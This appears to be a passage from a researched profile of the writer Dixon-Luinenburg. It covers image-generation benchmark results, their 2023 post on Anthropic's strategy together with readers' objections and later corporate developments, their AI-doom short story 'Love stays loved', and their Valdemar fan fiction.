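Binding has improved too, though less evenly. GenEval, a widely used test from 2023, includes prompts for two different objects, each with its own colour. A model that always drew both objects and both colours but assigned the colours at random would get half of these right. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports a binding score of 0.61 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1, not far above that level. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports 0.84 for its own model, which random assignment could not explain. The same model scored only 0.53 on counting, although GenEval never asks for more than four objects. GPT Image 1 scored 0.85 on counting.

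GenEval's scores may be too low because its automatic grader makes mistakes. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 images that the grader had failed and judged 190 of them correct. It did not recheck the images that had passed, so the number wrongly passed is unknown. According to *SANEval* (2026), current systems still fail at tasks such as giving each of several objects the right traits, placing objects correctly and drawing the right number of them.

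Counting remains the clearest failure. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) tested a small open model, FLUX.2 klein, on 64 kinds of object. According to an automatic counter, the model drew the right number 66% of the time when asked for two objects, 20% for six and 9% for eight. The counter was unreliable in crowded pictures, where it often found none of the objects that people could see.

*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators on requests for up to 100 objects and gave partial credit for coming close. On requests for up to 25 objects, the best commercial system scored below 0.75 out of 1, meaning it was off by more than a quarter on average. Above 75 objects, no commercial system scored more than 0.16, though human judges also often disagreed about such crowded pictures. The OpenAI images came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025, so they do not represent the company's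 current models.

Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that some objects land in the same place and merge. If a picture has room for *M* separate objects and the model places *n* of them at random, the expected number lost is roughly *n*(*n*−1)/2*M*. With room for 100, a request for five objects would lose about 0.1 and a request for 20 would lose nearly two. This may help explain why large numbers are so hard, and models did better when the prompt asked for a grid. It cannot explain why DALL-E 2 failed to draw five squares in a row, or why it put nine spots on a die.

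*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) is the hardest recent test, with 801 prompts intended to defeat the best systems. One is for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another is for twelve rhyming lines that all end in "-ation". The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each system met every hard requirement. "Consistency" includes keeping a character's hat, clothes and rings the same across the panels of a comic, which is close to what Dixon-Luinenburg wanted for illustrating fiction.

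| System | Text | Quantity | Consistency | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 dev (open model) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 30.4 | 13.2 | 9.8 | 14.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 41.5 | 17.1 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.2 | 24.3 | 27.2 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 65.4 | 40.8 | 30.0 | 40.5 |

Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, so these scores are a poor guide to everyday use. When a language model first rewrote the prompt to work out its details, the same image model's overall score more than doubled, which fits Branwen's view that much of the trouble lay in understanding the request. On spatial tasks, however, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote a program to draw each picture, did best at counting, but its images were less attractive.

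Nano Banana Pro met every requirement in 28% of the tasks that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating its own defeat. DALL-E 2 had similar trouble with the dress made of Kermit toys. None of these tests covers editing existing images, so they do not show whether a user can now make one computer levitate without moving the fan.

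## Anthropic's strategy and a story about expecting catastrophe

In early 2023, Dixon-Luinenburg was considering a job on the operations team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Former OpenAI researchers founded the company in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first, but the company was building the same kind of powerful models as its competitors. The job would have supported all the company's work, so Dixon-Luinenburg needed to know whether that work was likely to do more good than harm.

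Dixon-Luinenburg read a number of Anthropic's papers, spoke to people inside and outside the company, and published what they had learned in *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*. LessWrong's index of posts about the company, *Anthropic (org)*, dates the post to 15 February 2023. It contains only what Dixon-Luinenburg called "observations". They promised a more critical second post with their own conclusions, "Personal musings on Anthropic and incentives", and expected to publish it within a week or two.

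The second post does not seem to have been published. It is not in the index or in the list of posts on their profile, and neither shows whether they applied for the job.

### Seven premises

Anthropic planned to compete with OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, using models about as advanced as theirs. It had taken outside investment because such models are expensive. It was also hiring a product team, partly to do more red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and partly to earn its own revenue eventually. Dixon-Luinenburg understood its leaders to believe that nobody could solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, separately from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They thought this strategy made sense if seven premises were true:

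1. Nobody has an obviously better plan for solving alignment that avoids keeping up with the most advanced models.
2. Researchers do not understand deep learning, the method behind current AI, and have no theory of it. Experiments on current models are therefore the best way to learn.
3. AGI is likely enough to be an extension of deep learning and not a completely new kind of system.
4. The behaviour of current models is likely enough to matter in much more advanced ones.
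5. Progress on alignment, together with a good influence on the field, can outweigh the harm of speeding up AI.
6. Anthropic can give up profit, talented recruits or investors' goodwill for the sake of safety, and will still be able to in future.
7. Anthropic will be able to change course if a better idea appears or its strategy stops making sense.

Dixon-Luinenburg wanted to hear what people with more technical knowledge thought of the first four, and concentrated on the last three.

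They noted that if the third premise is false, Anthropic's research would be less useful, but its part in the race would also be less dangerous, because better language models would not necessarily bring AGI closer.

The fifth premise is that Anthropic's work speeds up the arrival of a solution to alignment by more, on average, than it speeds up the arrival of AGI. Dixon-Luinenburg allowed that AGI might arrive months or even years sooner as a result. Even if the premise is true, the solution could still arrive after AGI. For instance, to use an example that is not in the post, if AGI would have arrived in ten years and a solution in twenty, bringing AGI forward by two years and the solution by five would still leave the solution seven years late. Nobody can measure either speedup, since that would require knowing how the field would have developed without Anthropic.

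### The staff's reasons for confidence

Most of the evidence for the last three premises came from Anthropic's staff, who believed its leaders had thought very hard about how to stop the company drifting from its mission. The founders had led safety and policy work at OpenAI, and few people had left since. The company planned a new structure to keep its mission ahead of profit. Staff also said anyone could question whether releasing a model or publishing a paper might do harm.

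Anthropic tried to hire only people who took the risks of AI seriously, which is harder for a fast-growing company. Dixon-Luinenburg heard that its headcount had doubled three times in two years, or grown about 2.8-fold a year. This was much slower than the eightfold annual growth they had heard reported for OpenAI's early years, but at Anthropic's rate, nearly two-thirds of the staff would still have joined within the past year.

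Other arguments concerned competition. OpenAI was arguably already moving as fast as it could, so another competitor would not speed it up, and Anthropic might attract investors and customers who would otherwise have paid OpenAI. But Anthropic's success could also show how much money there is in AI. If that brought new investors into the field, Anthropic's funding would add to OpenAI's instead of replacing it.

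### Readers' objections

A reader called the staff's description of the founders misleading because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had led OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two language models that greatly advanced what AI could do. Someone else defended the description because Amodei had also led OpenAI's safety team. Both were right about his career, according to his LinkedIn profile. He ran the safety team from 2016 to 2018, then held senior research posts until the end of 2020 and led the building of the two models. Someone conceded in a further reply that GPT-3 could fairly be seen as a failure of judgement and a bad sign about Amodei's commitment to alignment, though he seemed to have kept some safety teams during that time. The staff's description was true, but it omitted the part of his career most relevant to the fifth premise.

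Another reader accepted that researchers should experiment on real systems, but did not see why these had to be the most advanced ones, or why Anthropic needed to be a "top player". Dixon-Luinenburg offered three reasons:

- Some of Anthropic's safety methods seemed to work only in large models. One was Constitutional AI, which trains a model with feedback from another AI that follows written principles.
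- Charitable funding would not cover the cost of working with the best models, so the company needed investors and revenue.
- A major AI company would have more influence on government policy.

Only the first argument explains why the research itself needs large models, and Dixon-Luinenburg invited someone more knowledgeable to confirm it. They also understood that some interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of a model, could begin on smaller models. The policy argument is a reason to be a leading company even if the research doesn't need large models.

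Several readers asked what it meant for Anthropic to take doubts seriously. One, who had worked in industry, had found that safety cultures often differ from what companies intend. Another said the phrase could mean anything from changing the whole strategy to listening politely until the objector gives up. Dixon-Luinenburg thought the answer was somewhere between those two. Staff had raised doubts, and the team had delayed a decision until it dealt with them, but it was hard to tell whether the decision had changed or had only come later. From what Dixon-Luinenburg had heard, Anthropic might well change direction if its staff made a credible case against advancing AI. But nobody had tested this, and people who join the company mostly agree with its strategy already.

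The same selection affects the post, since most of its sources supported Anthropic. One reader thought the introduction promised a more balanced analysis than the post delivered. Dixon-Luinenburg answered that they had deliberately kept what insiders told them separate from their own opinion, and edited the opening to make this clearer. Another reader, who thought a strategy should rule some actions out, finished the post without knowing what Anthropic's strategy was. Three weeks later Anthropic published its own account, *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It explained that the founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, and were not confident that it would go well.

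One commenter suggested that people who oppose faster AI progress might still take an alignment job at Anthropic. Another warned that such a job can also do harm, because training a model on human ratings makes it easier to sell as well as better behaved, and good safety research can improve a harmful company's reputation. Someone hired for operations would be even less able to support only the safety work.

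### Later evidence on the last three premises

Anthropic did create the trust its staff had mentioned, whose members have no financial interest in the company and elect four of its seven directors. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the LessWrong user loops, reported that one of those four seats was empty in October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with Amodei able to break a tie. The agreement governing the trust was not public. Anthropic prepared to sell shares that month with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It remained a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider more than shareholders' profit. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reported that the filing proposed giving the seven co-founders 50.1% of votes on general matters. This protects Anthropic from outside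 shareholders but makes the sixth premise depend heavily on the founders. They will also need patient investors, since The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that the company would lose billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market.

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. This counts against the fifth premise, though it does not show how much of the speed was due to Anthropic. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. No incident had forced the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*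 (2026) noted that Anthropic was also moving many researchers to safety work. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted a full pause and an international agreement. Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company has now made a real sacrifice for safety, which supports the sixth premise. The seventh is still untested, because it requires Anthropic to be able to leave the race.

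### *Love stays loved*

Dixon-Luinenburg had already imagined a bleaker outcome for companies that try to be careful in *Love stays loved (formerly "Skin")*, a short story written in mid-2022 and later posted on LessWrong. In the story, chief executives who give up profit for caution anger their boards and soon lose their jobs. Dixon-Luinenburg described it as "cosmic horror as a metaphor for living with a high p-doom". Cosmic horror is a genre about vast forces that are indifferent to people, and p(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.

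The unnamed narrator and her mother, Aria, share an inherited ability called Sight, which lets them see creatures that enter the world through cracks in reality. Most people never notice them. When the narrator is four, Aria has a breakdown after a bill she has worked on for five years fails in Congress, and the child goes into foster care. At twelve, she spends six happy months with Aria in a rented basement. Then they hear about a new data centre in Bangalore, and Aria leaves for India to try to give the world a few more years.

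The creatures increasingly resemble AI. Companies summon them with huge computers and sell their abilities. One app imitates people's social media posts, and later services write school essays and draw pictures on request. Users share tips for wording their "invocations", much as Dixon-Luinenburg had been exchanging DALL-E 2 prompts with readers that spring. The narrator insists that the creatures are not malevolent, and thinks people matter to them about as much as carbon atoms matter to people. She expects someone in search of profit to summon a creature powerful enough to use the planet for something else. Many people who worry about AI similarly argue that a system could destroy humanity without hating it, by pursuing some other goal.

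Sight is also a skill. Aria teaches her daughter that the mind avoids frightening things without noticing, for instance by deciding that it has seen something before. Nearly all such lapses are harmless and one in a million is not, but the whole world takes the risk every second. A short calculation, again not in the story, shows how this adds up. If each second carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* seconds would be

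1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^*n*.

After a million seconds, or less than twelve days, the cumulative chance is about 63%. Real risks are less constant and less well known, but the example shows how someone can consider almost every moment safe and still expect catastrophe.

Aria's forecasts also get worse, each putting the end of the world at an earlier date than the one before. When she meets the narrator's father, she gives the world fifty years. At least fourteen years later she says perhaps twenty, and when her daughter is 21 she is sure it will be less than ten. At school, the narrator learns to recognise many kinds of laughter from people she tells about the expected catastrophe. The only kind that makes her less lonely comes from people who understand and find it absurd anyway.

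### Living normally

The narrator and Aria meet for the last time in a San Francisco coffee shop. They mostly agree about the forecast but not about how to live with it. The daughter wants an ordinary life, including children, in the only world she has. She reminds Aria that Aria knew what was coming and had a child anyway. This is an accusation, but also an argument that if Aria was right to have a daughter, the daughter may be right to want a child too.

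Aria says she doesn't regret having her daughter. She regrets driving the father away and trying to do her work alone instead of asking for help. The daughter is angry about her childhood, but she doesn't wish that Aria had lied to her or put playdates ahead of the cracks. She is thinking of leaving college and plans to keep doing what little good she can. Neither settles whether she should have children. One reader argued that parents do a child no harm, because very few people regret having lived, however briefly. That argument is less convincing when a parent's fear harms the child's early years, as it did the narrator's.

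These are the characters' opinions. Aria treats the end as almost certain, and the narrator thinks the whole planet is insane. Dixon-Luinenburg gave no p(doom) of their own when they introduced the story. In their post on Anthropic, written several months after the story, they were much more open to the idea that a company might develop AI carefully.

The story ends with a postscript that GPT-3 wrote after Dixon-Luinenburg prompted it with an abridged version of the story. The postscript starts a new plot about mysterious windows opening in San Francisco. One reader thought it read like the start of a formulaic adventure novel for teenagers and tried the same task with ChatGPT. The result suited the story better but repeated too many of its phrases.

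### Real danger or shared conviction

A reader who believed in many of the same risks asked how anyone could tell whether the shadows are real. Perhaps some people are simply drawn to groups that claim to see what everyone else misses. The reader disliked this attitude and tried to discuss AI with friends without hiding their own beliefs or scaring anyone off.

Readers can't answer the question from the plot, because the author chose to make the creatures real in it. But the narrator, at six, suggests a good answer, which is that evidence outsiders can check is worth more than agreement among people who say they have Sight. When her father says he can't do anything about the creatures because he can't see them, she shouts that nobody can see atoms either, and people still built microscopes and particle colliders.

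Aria's group passes one such check. She guesses how a company is keeping its gateway to the creatures open, and within a week a stranger who has copied the method proves her right. Her main prediction is harder to test. She tells her daughter she would offer a bet on it, but winning would be no use to her. Outsiders can judge a group like hers only by what it predicts along the way, and correct predictions about how a technology works don't establish that the group is right about its eventual consequences.

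Other replies show that people can feel the same doom about very different threats, which makes the feeling weak evidence of which threats are real. One reader had begun a very similar story at about the same time, but its dangers were climate change, disinformation and political collapse. Another recognised their own mother in Aria and thought the thing she had fought was either none of the usual enemies or all of them.

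### Fiction set in Valdemar

Dixon-Luinenburg has also published a much longer work on Archive of Our Own, *A Song for Two Voices*. This twelve-part series, dated April 2018 to January 2023, retells *The Last Herald-Mage*, Mercedes Lackey's fantasy trilogy about the kingdom of Valdemar. Dixon-Luinenburg calls the series "rationalfic", a label for fiction whose characters try to solve their problems by careful reasoning. Their enemies do the same, so even reasonable decisions can turn out badly.

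The hero, Vanyel, is a powerful mage who has a vision of dying in a war against Leareth, a dark mage in the north. The two begin talking in dreams, and Vanyel spends years trying to decide whether he can trust Leareth. After more than a decade, Leareth reveals his full plan. The people around Vanyel want more than Leareth's own word, so they look for an outside account of his history, much as readers of the Anthropic post wanted to hear from the company's critics. They find one, but it does not settle whether Leareth can be trusted, and many people die before the epilogue.

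Dixon-Luinenburg warns new readers that the series starts slowly and that its effective altruist themes become clearer towards the end of the second book. One reader recommended it to other effective altruists as a better portrait of them than *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, because its characters try to do good as a community with limited resources rather than waiting for a single hero to save everyone.
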